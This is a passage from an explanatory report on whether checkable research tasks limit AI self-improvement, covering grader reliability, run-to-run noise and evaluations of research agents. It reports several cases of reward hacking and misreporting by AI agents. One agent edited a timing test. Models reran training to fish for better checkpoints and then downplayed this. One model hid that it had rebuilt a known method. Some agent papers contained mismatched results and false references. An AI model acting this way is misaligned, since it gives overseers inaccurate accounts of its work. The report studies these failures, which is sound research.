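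Using a Claude judge is another limitation. The judge was told that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse detour. The judge may also be biased toward the way Claude models write. Its verdicts in the 127 other cases show that it does not always prefer the model's suggestion, but a judge that based its verdicts only on the known outcome would produce the same pattern.

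The improvement over time is more informative, because the moments were the same for every model. But with 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Anthropic describes the result as an early signal. A stronger test would be to ask other researchers for suggestions at the same moments, then try a random sample of all the suggestions.

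### How much optimization a grader can withstand

An imperfect grader can be good enough for choosing among a fixed set of ideas. Suppose that idea quality and the grader's errors are normally distributed and the errors are random. If the grader's scores have a correlation *ρ* with true quality, it picks the better of two ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. An accuracy of 64% therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.43, and 77% to 0.75. The best of 100 ideas is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. The idea the grader scores highest would be 1.1 above average at 64% accuracy and 1.9 at 77%. With 1,000 ideas, the figure at 64% accuracy would rise to 1.4, so under these assumptions more search still helps, but with diminishing returns.

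Real graders can do worse than this because some of their errors are systematic. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard and optimized against graders with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They found that optimization behaves much like choosing among random values with noisy feedback. But they describe a limit on how far a model can move from its starting point before quality levels off or falls.

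More capable models reach this limit sooner when trained against a grader. In the story experiment, with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning grader, models with up to 1.7 billion parameters were still near their peak after about 460 steps. A 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and an 8-billion-parameter model around step 130. This is a problem for self-improvement because a working loop produces a more capable model each round, so its grader has to improve too. Simonds and colleagues leave open whether models get better at exploiting graders faster than graders get better at detecting it.

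A grader can sometimes be less capable than the model it trains. GPT-4o scored only 42% in the integration contest, but as a judge it helped train another model from 50% to 67%, and that model was still improving when the experiment ended. Checking an integral is much easier than finding one, so a weak grader can be useful for a long time. For medical advice, stories and research ideas, the difference in difficulty between checking and producing is smaller or unknown.

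Developers can also stop training before quality falls, which preserves the gains but does not add to them. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no outside judge by comparing how readily a model writes certain answers with and without the rubric in its instructions. When the difference stopped shrinking, the model had usually stopped improving, and this signal peaked within 100 training steps of when the judges' scores did.

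On present evidence, small graders of open-ended work stay reliable for a few hundred training steps, and stronger ones for at least as long as experiments have run so far. Training for longer requires new information about quality from outside the loop, such as expert scores for the latest outputs or experimental results. A trained grader reduces how often the loop needs this information, so the loop can run faster than human review would allow. But nobody has shown that a loop can run indefinitely without such information in open-ended work.

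## Which machine learning research tasks can be checked automatically

AI research can get much of this outside information from its own experiments. A measurement can settle some research questions within minutes, but others take months or have no agreed measurement. Whether results can be checked easily enough for AI self-improvement therefore depends on the task.

### Epoch AI's list of tasks

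In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, lists over 60 research and development tasks at leading AI companies. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks. It is too coarse for this purpose, since one of its tasks for computer scientists is to "develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the six categories in Epoch AI's list as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Run, for example, includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large computing clusters working.

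Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task and a person approves the output, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective".

The ratings describe who does the work, not whether a machine can check it. A model might write most of a laboratory's progress reports even though no program can distinguish a good report from a bad one.

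In the earlier *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers. They thought that writing experimental code, debugging, and monitoring training runs would be easier to automate than choosing research directions and analyzing results. They were unsure or divided about detailed planning, making code more efficient, and organizing training across many machines. Two expected agents to turn plain-language descriptions into finished experiments within five years, and two expected only modest help from AI.

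### Twelve tasks and their checks

The table sorts twelve tasks by how well a machine can check them. A dagger marks an entry supported by published evidence. The other entries are estimates, and every rating in the last column is the author's judgment, not Epoch AI's.

| Task | Available check | Cost and delay | Noise | How to game it | Does a small test predict a large one? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
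| Kernel optimization | Same output in less time | Seconds | Low with repeated timing | Change the timing code† | Yes, on sizes from real use† | Cheap |
| Debugging | The failure disappears and tests still pass | Minutes, or days for rare faults | Low, unless the fault comes and goes | Hide the error or edit the test† | Not for faults that appear only at scale | Cheap |
| Implementing an experiment | Tests, or reproducing a known result | Minutes to hours | Low | Pass the tests but run a different experiment | Mostly | Partial |
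| Hyperparameter tuning | Loss on held-out text | One or more training runs | Moderate† | Keep lucky seeds† | Partly, since the best settings change with size | Partial |
| Architecture changes | Loss at equal time or computation | Many runs, plus retuning | Moderate† | Compare with a badly tuned baseline | Sometimes† | Partial |
| Data filtering | Scores of models trained on the data | One or more runs per dataset | High for small models† | Pick text that resembles the test | Partly, depending on training settings† | Partial |
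| Monitoring training runs | Whether the run later fails | Hours to weeks | High, since failures are rare | Raise an alarm at everything | Poorly | Partial |
| Environment building | Solutions known to be good or bad, and gains after training | Minutes for the solutions, weeks for the gains | Moderate | Choose easy cases | Unknown | Partial |
| Interpreting anomalies | Undo the suspected cause and run again | One or more runs per suspect | High for small effects | Tell a plausible story and skip the rerun | Often not | Partial |
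| Benchmark design | Whether scores predict success in real use | Months | High | Choose questions that flatter one's own model | Unknown | Poor |
| Deciding what to scale up | The large run itself | Months and millions of dollars | Very high, with one run and no comparison | Judge by whichever score rose | This is the question itself | Poor |
| Choosing a research direction | Later results and expert opinion | Years | Very high | Choose what is fashionable or easy to measure | No small version exists | Poor |

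Kernel optimization and debugging come closest to meeting Wei's five conditions, as long as the agent cannot alter the measurement. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that reported making a program 5.1 times as fast, but most of the gain came from its edits to the speed test.

Seven of the twelve tasks fall between checkable and uncheckable because their scores are slow, noisy or incomplete. This count depends on how finely one divides the work and gives every task the same weight, so it does not mean that seven twelfths of AI research is partly checkable. But it suggests that dividing work into only checkable and uncheckable leaves out much of what laboratories do.

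*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, also finds that how well research can be checked is a matter of degree. It sorts research areas into eight tiers by the best check available for each, and most research by language model agents falls near the bottom. Benchmarks for research agents are in the second tier from the top, so high scores on them are weak evidence about work in the lower tiers.

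### The number of runs needed to detect a small gain

Researchers usually test a new hyperparameter or architecture by training a model with and without the change. But two runs of the same code end with slightly different losses if their random seeds differ. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) shows that a loop which runs each version once and keeps the better one accepts a useless change half the time. In the paper's experiment, a change that only renamed a variable passed 8 times out of 20.

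More runs reduce the noise. If a laboratory runs each version *n* times, the difference between the two average losses has a standard deviation of √(2/*n*), measured in units of the standard deviation between single runs. Let *d* be the true gain in the same units. To detect it reliably, *d* has to be *z*₁ + *z*₂ times as large as √(2/*n*), which gives

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/*d*².

A *z*₁ of 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and a *z*₂ of 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. For a gain of half a standard deviation,

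*n* = 2 × 2.80²/0.5² ≈ 63.

The laboratory needs 63 runs of each version, or 126 in total. Detecting a gain of one standard deviation would take 16 runs of each, and detecting a gain of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570.

Of the 5% of useless changes that appear to have an effect, half appear harmful, so 2.5% of useless changes pass as improvements. Even this rate can be too high for a self-improvement loop. If 1 proposal in 100 helps, only 24% of the accepted changes are real improvements. Lowering the rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 89%, but it would take about 124 runs of each version.

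The time and money this check takes depend on the length of a run. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a record attempt in the nanoGPT speedrun at a time when a run took about 80 seconds, so 126 runs would take 2.8 hours on one machine with eight processors. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying he trained a model of GPT-2's quality in 3.04 hours for about $73. At that rate, 126 runs would take one machine 16 days and cost about $9,200. If a single run cost $1 million, the same test would cost $126 million.

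But a gain of half a standard deviation is tiny. In djdumpling's tests, cutting 30 training steps saved 1.64 seconds and raised the loss by 0.0038. At that rate, half a standard deviation (about 0.0007) equals roughly 0.3 seconds, or 0.4% of the training time. Detecting a 1% saving would take about ten runs of each version, while a single pair of runs would be enough to detect a discovery as large as Muon. Noise matters most for the long series of small improvements that Patel and Clark rely on.

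### Ways to use fewer runs

A laboratory that has already measured its current version very precisely only needs to run the new version repeatedly. This halves the variance of the comparison, so 32 runs are enough to detect a gain of half a standard deviation. But in a self-improvement loop, each accepted change creates a new baseline, which the laboratory then has to measure just as precisely.

Testing several changes at once saves more. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) trained small language models with 16 combinations of design choices and repeated each combination. Every run provided information about every choice, so the standard error (the typical error of the estimated effect) was only 0.0013 for each choice. The repeated runs also showed that an earlier noise estimate, based on one run per combination, was several times too high and could have led the researchers to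 dismiss real gains as noise.

Most bad ideas also fail quickly. About a third of djdumpling's ideas failed after one run, and the rest went on to eight runs. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) uses a similar procedure in an automated loop. The system first measures how much its score varies between seeds. It runs a candidate a second time only if the first run is inconclusive, then reruns the best few candidates on new seeds before crediting an improvement.

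Repeating the largest runs many times is still too expensive. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) trained each of two models three times on a trillion tokens, and the losses differed by at most 0.03% to 0.06%. The relative noise is similar in the speedrun, where the standard deviation is about 0.04% of the loss, although three runs may understate the noise at large scale. The difficulty at that scale therefore comes more from how few runs a laboratory can afford than from noisier runs.

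### The significance rule of the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun avoids part of this expense by using an easier test. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's continually updated page, requires a new record to reach an average loss of at most 3.28, with *p* < 0.01. If the true average were no better than 3.28, results as good as those submitted would occur less than 1% of the time.

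The rule compares one set of runs with a fixed number, which takes fewer runs than comparing two sets. If an entry's true average loss is half a standard deviation below 3.28, about 40 runs give it an 80% chance of passing. An equally strict test of whether one version's loss is half a standard deviation lower than another's would take about 80 runs of each, or 160 in total.

djdumpling's entry illustrates the difference. It adjusts the attention mechanism slightly and trains for 30 fewer steps. Over ten runs, its average loss was 3.27865, about four standard errors below the limit, which gives a *p* of about 0.0014. The post presents this figure as evidence of a lower loss than the previous record's, but the published averages do not support that. The previous record averaged 3.27941, only 1.3 standard errors higher, and establishing a difference of that size would take about 44 runs of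 each version. The entry did not need a lower loss, however. It was 0.55 seconds faster, far more than the variation in timing, and the old code missed the limit clearly when it also trained for 30 fewer steps.

Jordan and colleagues waive the significance test for changes that only make the same calculations run faster, since these should not affect the loss. In 2025, one record holder ran tests and found that two such records had an average loss of 3.281, just above the limit, and that two others probably exceeded it too. Jordan concluded that the most likely cause was a change made to some numerical constants when an older record was re-timed, and let the four records stand. Restoring the old constants and repeating the runs would have tested this explanation. In AI research, a score is often enough to detect a problem and to test a suspected cause, but someone has to think of the cause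 before it can be tested.

The rule can also fail if entrants report their results selectively. Zanolini and Le point out that entrants decide how many runs to make and which logs to post. An entry whose true average is exactly 3.28 has a 1% chance of passing with a single, unselected set of runs. With 100 sets to choose from, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. A contest for faster kernels guards against this by having the organizers rerun the top 25 entries on data entrants have not seen.

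Exact scores can also mislead if entrants can influence the test. In a contest to improve a circuit for quantum computers, the submitted circuit determined the test inputs, so entrants could alter a meaningless number until they got favorable ones. Of 400 accepted changes, 19 only changed that number.

Organizers can also require a larger gain. The rules of another contest, *record submissions*, require an improvement of at least 0.005 nats (the unit of loss under natural logarithms), again with *p* < 0.01. If the noise is similar to the speedrun's, this gain is more than three standard deviations, so a few runs are enough to confirm it. But the rule would reject ten successive real gains of 0.001 nats, even though they would add up to twice the required amount.

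### Scores that mislead even without noise

Repeating runs reduces random error but does not help if the small test favors the wrong candidate. The evidence is mixed on whether small tests favor the right architecture changes. Jordan and colleagues enlarged an October 2024 version of the speedrun model to 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched the largest GPT-2 on one benchmark for $233 instead of $576. *Aster* (2026) notes that Muon later helped train Kimi K2. Jordan and colleagues still expect some of the contest's techniques to fail at larger scale.

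A new design also needs to be tested with settings that suit it. Prime Intellect saw its agents drop promising optimizers because the agents had not adjusted basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. The agents' measurements may have been accurate, but they did not show how well the optimizers could perform with better settings.

Data filtering is harder to check. Developers usually compare datasets as Patel and Han did, by training small models on them. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that small models' benchmark scores are noisy or no better than guessing, and that loss on general text is a poor guide to later performance. *DataDecide* (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes with three seeds each. Even for models with a billion parameters, the standard deviation of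 accuracy between runs was as high as 2 percentage points for some datasets. With that much noise and three runs per dataset, researchers can reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more.

Which dataset wins may also depend on the training settings. Laboratories often train all the small models with identical settings to make the comparison fair, but they later tune the large model to its data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that even minor changes in the learning rate could change which dataset came out ahead. It proposes training the small models with a very low learning rate, which made their ranking of datasets a more reliable guide to results with larger, well-tuned models. A task's place in the table can therefore change as research improves the check.

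An environment's grader also needs checking. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an agent that selects an open problem and writes a verifier for it, along with at least four test cases whose outcomes are known. A separate program checks that the verifier scores the valid cases correctly and gives the invalid ones no credit. Another agent then looks for flaws. These checks catch crude mistakes, but a verifier that is wrong 20% of the time would still pass four independent test cases 41% of the time. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) instead tracks how often verifiers wrongly accept or reject an agent's work.

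Validating a verifier is worth the effort because a good one can grade many attempts. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) compares this to an instrument in a medical laboratory, which staff validate against reference samples and then use without rechecking every result. The comparison works for a narrow, repeated task but not for a research agent that faces a new question each time. Even with a perfect grader, developers can learn whether an environment teaches a useful skill only by training a model in it and testing the model elsewhere.

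The decision to scale up is harder still to check, because a laboratory seldom makes a second large run to test the alternative. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that such decisions matter more than the easily measured work. Loss and training speed are simple to verify, but in its view they did not limit progress in 2025. Researchers relied more on studying their data, developing intuitions and trying large runs on a hunch. For example, the team training Tülu 3, an open model, found that a small set of instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. Interconnects calls this "a lucky find" that no one could have reached by optimizing a score.

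The example is less clear than that, because once the team had the data, ordinary benchmarks could measure the improvement in mathematics. An automated system that tested many small datasets on many benchmarks might find similar effects, although it would need a lot of computing time and a way to avoid false positives. A commenter on the essay objects that forecasts of very fast progress assume AI will surpass people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. If that happened, it would answer the argument, but the assumption leaves open how AI would learn the parts that have no good score.

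### Checking the agent that does the work

As with self-play programs, an improvement to an agent is harder to check than the agent's output. A developer can time a single kernel accurately, but to find out whether a new version of an agent writes better kernels, the developer has to run the old and new versions on many problems, and an agent's results vary from one attempt to the next.

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) calculates how large a difference such a comparison can detect, using the same 5% and 80% standards as above. With 40 kernels and one language model, one agent setup would have to produce code 1.3 times as fast as another's for the difference to be detected. With a more erratic model, the code would have to be twice as fast. Each in a series of 5% improvements to the agent would therefore go undetected, even though the speed of every kernel it writes is easy to measure. The number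 of kernels needed grows with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a 5% gain with the steadier model would take about 1,100 kernels.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026) timed finished programs again without letting the agents change them. Timing errors accounted for about a third of the variance between independent runs of an agent, and differences in the programs accounted for the rest, although this division is very uncertain.

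Training a model adds another source of variation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model repeatedly with the same data and settings but different random seeds. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the error that researchers usually report, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

### Whether automation follows verifiability

*Research with AI Agents* holds that agents save the most effort where automatic verification is possible. Results since Owen's interviews partly support this. In 2024, researchers were unsure whether AI could make code more efficient. AlphaEvolve and Claude have since achieved large speedups on this work, which is easy to score. People still do most of the work of choosing research directions, which is hard to score.

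But Owen's interviews also suggest other explanations. Interviewees cited ease of verification as a reason to expect automation only when discussing debugging. They thought monitoring would be easy to automate because it is repetitive, and writing code because coding assistants were already improving. Analysis and high-level planning seemed hard to automate because they require deep reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Tasks that are hard to check often require new ideas too, so a simple comparison of tasks cannot separate the two causes.

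*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats novelty and verifiability as separate dimensions, since even a perfect check does not supply new ideas. The best tasks for testing which matters more to agents' performance are those where one dimension makes the task easier and the other makes it harder. For example, a new algorithm with a full set of tests is hard to invent but easy to check, while a standard report is easy to write but hard to check automatically. Agents should do better on the algorithm if verifiability matters more, and better on the report if novelty does.

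Epoch AI's ratings cannot show whether verification affects how well AI learns a task, because human review is part of their definition. A task that people have to check can hardly reach 5, however well AI performs it, so the ratings would correlate somewhat with verifiability even if verification had no effect on learning.

A fairer study would rate verifiability separately, possibly using the method in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026). That paper scores tasks from other occupations from 1 to 10 on eight scales and requires a written justification before each score. The first scale runs from exact checks to contested professional judgment. Raters could apply this scale to Epoch AI's tasks without seeing the automation ratings. Researchers could then compare the scores with how often AI completes each task well, controlling for novelty. With 60 tasks, the study could reliably detect a correlation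 of about 0.35.

Success would be hardest to measure on tasks that have no good score, because experts would have to judge many results without knowing who produced them. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, concludes that existing benchmarks and other evidence are not enough to measure how far AI has automated AI research.

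## How AI agents fare on research with and without a fixed score

If verification limits what AI agents can do, they should do best at research with a fast, exact score and worst at research with no score. The 2026 experiments follow this pattern. But the tasks also differ in how much originality they require, and several results have other plausible explanations.

### Speeding up training code

In the task with the clearest score, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. Anthropic repeats this test every time it releases a model, and the speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview.

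A skilled person achieved the speedup of 4 times in a day's work, and might get much further with several weeks. Anthropic considers the comparison between models, and with a person on the same task, more informative than the size of the speedup.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the benefit of a newer model over an older one in working hours. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those using Opus 4.6, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. The study does not show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI.

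High scores on such tasks seldom come from new ideas. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 agent solutions to scored AI research tasks. Of these, 111 combined several known techniques, 16 exploited a shortcut in the evaluation, and only three contained a novel approach. Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, tested agents on ten machine learning competitions and found that the agents tried novel approaches but could not turn them into better scores. An agent can speed up code very well with known techniques, but these may not be enough to invent a training method.

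### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether agents can make such an invention. The test compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the paper that introduced SDPO and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a method that beat a strong existing one.

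The agents were scored on the performance of a model trained with their method. But each measurement required a training run, and repeated runs of the same method gave different results. If one run took 100 processor-hours, the budget would allow 30 runs, but reliably detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes 32, with 16 for each version. By contrast, an agent that speeds up code can often test a change within minutes.

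On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the existing method, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores after similar training times and left out gains outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Even this improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods Sol had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, and the best of ten such runs scores on average 1.5 standard deviations too high. Both recognized in their transcripts that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also presented the methods as more original than they were.

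Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking but leave open whether the models were cheating intentionally or were confused. Sol may be unusually prone to reward hacking. R&D World reports that METR had detected cheating by Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated. Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves despite the automatic score.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of all by partly rebuilding SDPO, although it did not acknowledge this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. In a separate test, Fable 5 received the text of the paper and still fell short of the original result. So besides lacking ideas, the agents had trouble carrying out one they already knew. Noise may have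 contributed, since a few unlucky runs can make a good method look useless.

Epoch AI's test covers only one invention, SDPO, which was a success. Many human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. If those limits applied during the test, the result understates what the underlying model could do.

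### Answering an open research question

Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents no score to improve, and their experts rejected both agent-written papers. In their method, "shadow evaluation", an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then review the agent's work as if for a leading conference.

One question was whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits that can be controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate because the incoming data has changed. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional processor time and access to the web. On a scale from 1 to 6, the reviewers gave the personality paper a 2 and the detector paper a 1.

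The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer writing. Of the eleven project collaborators who answered a question about this, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

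The logs show that the agents then gave up on these ideas too soon. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one approach after five. The detector agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours, based on small tests. It had 110 hours left but tried no other approach, and instead wrote a paper arguing that a detector of this kind could not work. One reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

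The agents made poor use of the feedback they had, so better feedback would not necessarily have helped. They could consult several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. In about 15 rounds, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. But it listed the most serious faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to redesign their experiments.

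Both agents also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent and ignored some of their instructions. For example, both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive claims that failed further tests, and a lead agent caught five cases in which its helpers had made up or misrepresented results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that inflated its score in InnovationEval. This time it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. A noisy score may have led it to cheat when an open question did not, but the difference could also be chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

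### The evaluators' possible bias

Some members of the core team are known for arguing that runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced which questions they chose, how they designed the experiment and what they noticed in the logs. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. One member of the core team co-wrote the original detector paper.

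To reduce these risks, the team recruited collaborators with other views and asked twelve of them for predictions before sharing any results. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. The team also published the reviews and many of the logs. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for future evaluations.

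Bias alone probably does not explain the rejections, since the agents' own AI reviewers also rejected the papers. Bias could have more influence on explanations of why the agents did poorly. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, had poor judgment or stuck to an early belief. The study's design may also have contributed, because the agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure. That may have pushed the detector agent toward its sweeping negative claim.

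### Automated reviewers and ResearchArena

A reliable AI reviewer would give open-ended research the score it lacks, and developers could use it to train better research agents. The rejections in the shadow evaluations do not show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would also have rejected them.

Tests of AI reviewers on human-written papers give mixed results. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes a reviewer that combines five AI-written reviews of each paper. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and on rejected ones, was 69%, compared with 66% for human reviewers. Guessing would give 50%. The human figure is low because peer review is unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two committees judged the same conference papers and disagreed on about a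 quarter of them.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, another automated reviewer that sees only the paper. Judging by the text of its reviews, it would have accepted 76% of the papers that a leading conference had accepted and 52% of those the conference had rejected, a balanced accuracy of 62%. At the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, only 41% of the papers this reviewer approved would have been accepted by the conference, so its approval is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

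In the main part of their study, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117. The automated reviewer gave the papers from Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, about the same average score as human submissions to the conference. Zhang and colleagues then had AI reviewers examine the code and logs along with each paper, and inspected all the papers themselves. The scores in the table are out of 10.

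| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

The scores in the first two rows come from different reviewers, so access to the files may not account for the whole drop. The mismatches are stronger evidence, because anyone can compare a number in a paper with the number in the results file. An automatic reviewer with the files can therefore check whether a paper reports its experiments honestly. Checking whether the experiments were worth running is much harder. Codex, the most honest of the three agents, often avoided false claims by presenting its work as a small pilot study, which left it with little evidence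 for any larger conclusion.

The researchers judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a leading conference. Codex's average score fell slightly when it repeated eight of the topics on much more powerful hardware. But the papers cost only about $9 each to produce, and the models were older than those in the shadow evaluations.

### Missing verification, weak judgment and other explanations

The results so far suggest that agents do worse as the score gets less reliable, but the experiments used different models and tasks. Opus 4.8 provides the closest thing to a comparison within one model. It failed both shadow evaluations, but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports that Opus 4.8's best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers when public benchmarks supplied the score. Agents also outperformed two researchers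 in Anthropic's study of weak models supervising stronger ones, which also had a clear score. These results support the view that verification matters, although well-measured problems may also need fewer new ideas.

Some of what went wrong looks like poor judgment rather than missing verification. The detector agent had negative feedback from its AI reviewers and still did not change course. In InnovationEval, the agents had a score and used part of their budget to inflate it. A careful researcher would have measured the noise first and then spent the remaining runs on the most promising ideas.

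But poor judgment may result from a lack of verification in training, where developers can easily reward a model for passing a test but not for knowing when to abandon a project. If models learn mainly what developers can score, they will begin open-ended research with strong engineering skills and weak judgment, and a better scoring method during the project will not fully make up for this. This explanation is compatible with the view that self-improvement depends on cheap verification, but it makes the view harder to test, because a failure on a task with a good scoring method could then count in its favor.

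Epoch AI could distinguish between some of these explanations by running every candidate method 30 times at its own expense and giving the agents only the average score. If the agents then matched SDPO, the main obstacle would have been the cost and noise of the score. If they still failed, the cause would more likely be a lack of ideas or skill.

Limits of the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, probably explain less. In the shadow evaluations, a bug wiped the agent's working memory 14 times in the detector run and five times in the personality run, but the two papers had similar faults. The repeat with Sol used OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and again the experiments were too small and the agent made no original contribution. This time, though, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, before it had properly tested its best idea. Kirgis and colleagues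 also asked Fable 5 to improve their original scaffold, with little success. However, they put less work into adapting Codex, so a much better scaffold might still help.

Small samples are a more serious problem. Agents that could answer such questions half the time would still fail both questions in a sample of two a quarter of the time, so the shadow evaluations cannot rule out a substantial success rate, even though the logs show the same faults in every run. The ResearchArena sample is much larger, but it consists of cheap papers from older agents.

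### Newer models

The models in these experiments are no longer the best available. In the shadow evaluations, giving Opus 4.8 more time to reason improved its writing and its literature review, so a stronger model might do better. OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 show that a model can have original ideas in a field with exact checks, so a general lack of creativity is a less convincing explanation.

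Kirgis and colleagues plan more shadow evaluations with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, and Epoch AI plans to repeat InnovationEval with other inventions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists no repeat among its publications from October 30 to November 18, 2026. A new test will need an invention the models have not seen, because Astra and Fable 5.1 knew the answer to the first test.

Other evaluations offer indirect evidence. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a restricted version of the nanoGPT speedrun, a task METR (2026) had also used to test Claude Opus 5.5. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 likewise describes the model as far from able to replace the company's research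 scientists and engineers.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two in the title, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. These models score far higher on benchmarks than Opus 4.8 did, but they are not yet dependable at ordinary professional work. The tasks did not require inventing anything, so the result does not show how the same models would do on an unpublished research question.

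## Whether speeding up only the checkable work is enough

If agents keep doing well at research that can be scored and poorly at research that can't, people will have to continue to choose the projects and judge the results. AI research could still become much faster, but the share of the work left to people would limit the speedup, which could keep growing only if that share kept shrinking.

### Amdahl's law

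Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the speedup. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

*S* = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work 50 times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 1.6, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 21.6 days and the whole is about 4.6 times as fast. Even if the 80 days shrank to nothing, the project would take 20 days, so the speedup can never exceed 5.

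Claude's 52-fold speedup of training code measures how fast the finished code runs, not how quickly researchers get their work done, so it is not a value of *s*.

### Ways around the limit

One reply is that the checkable share of the work can grow. Developers have already built graders for proofs and medical answers, which once needed a human reader. If the human share fell from 20% to 10%, the limit on the overall speedup would rise from 5 times to 10 times. This is a good reply, but it means that further acceleration depends on finding new ways to check work.

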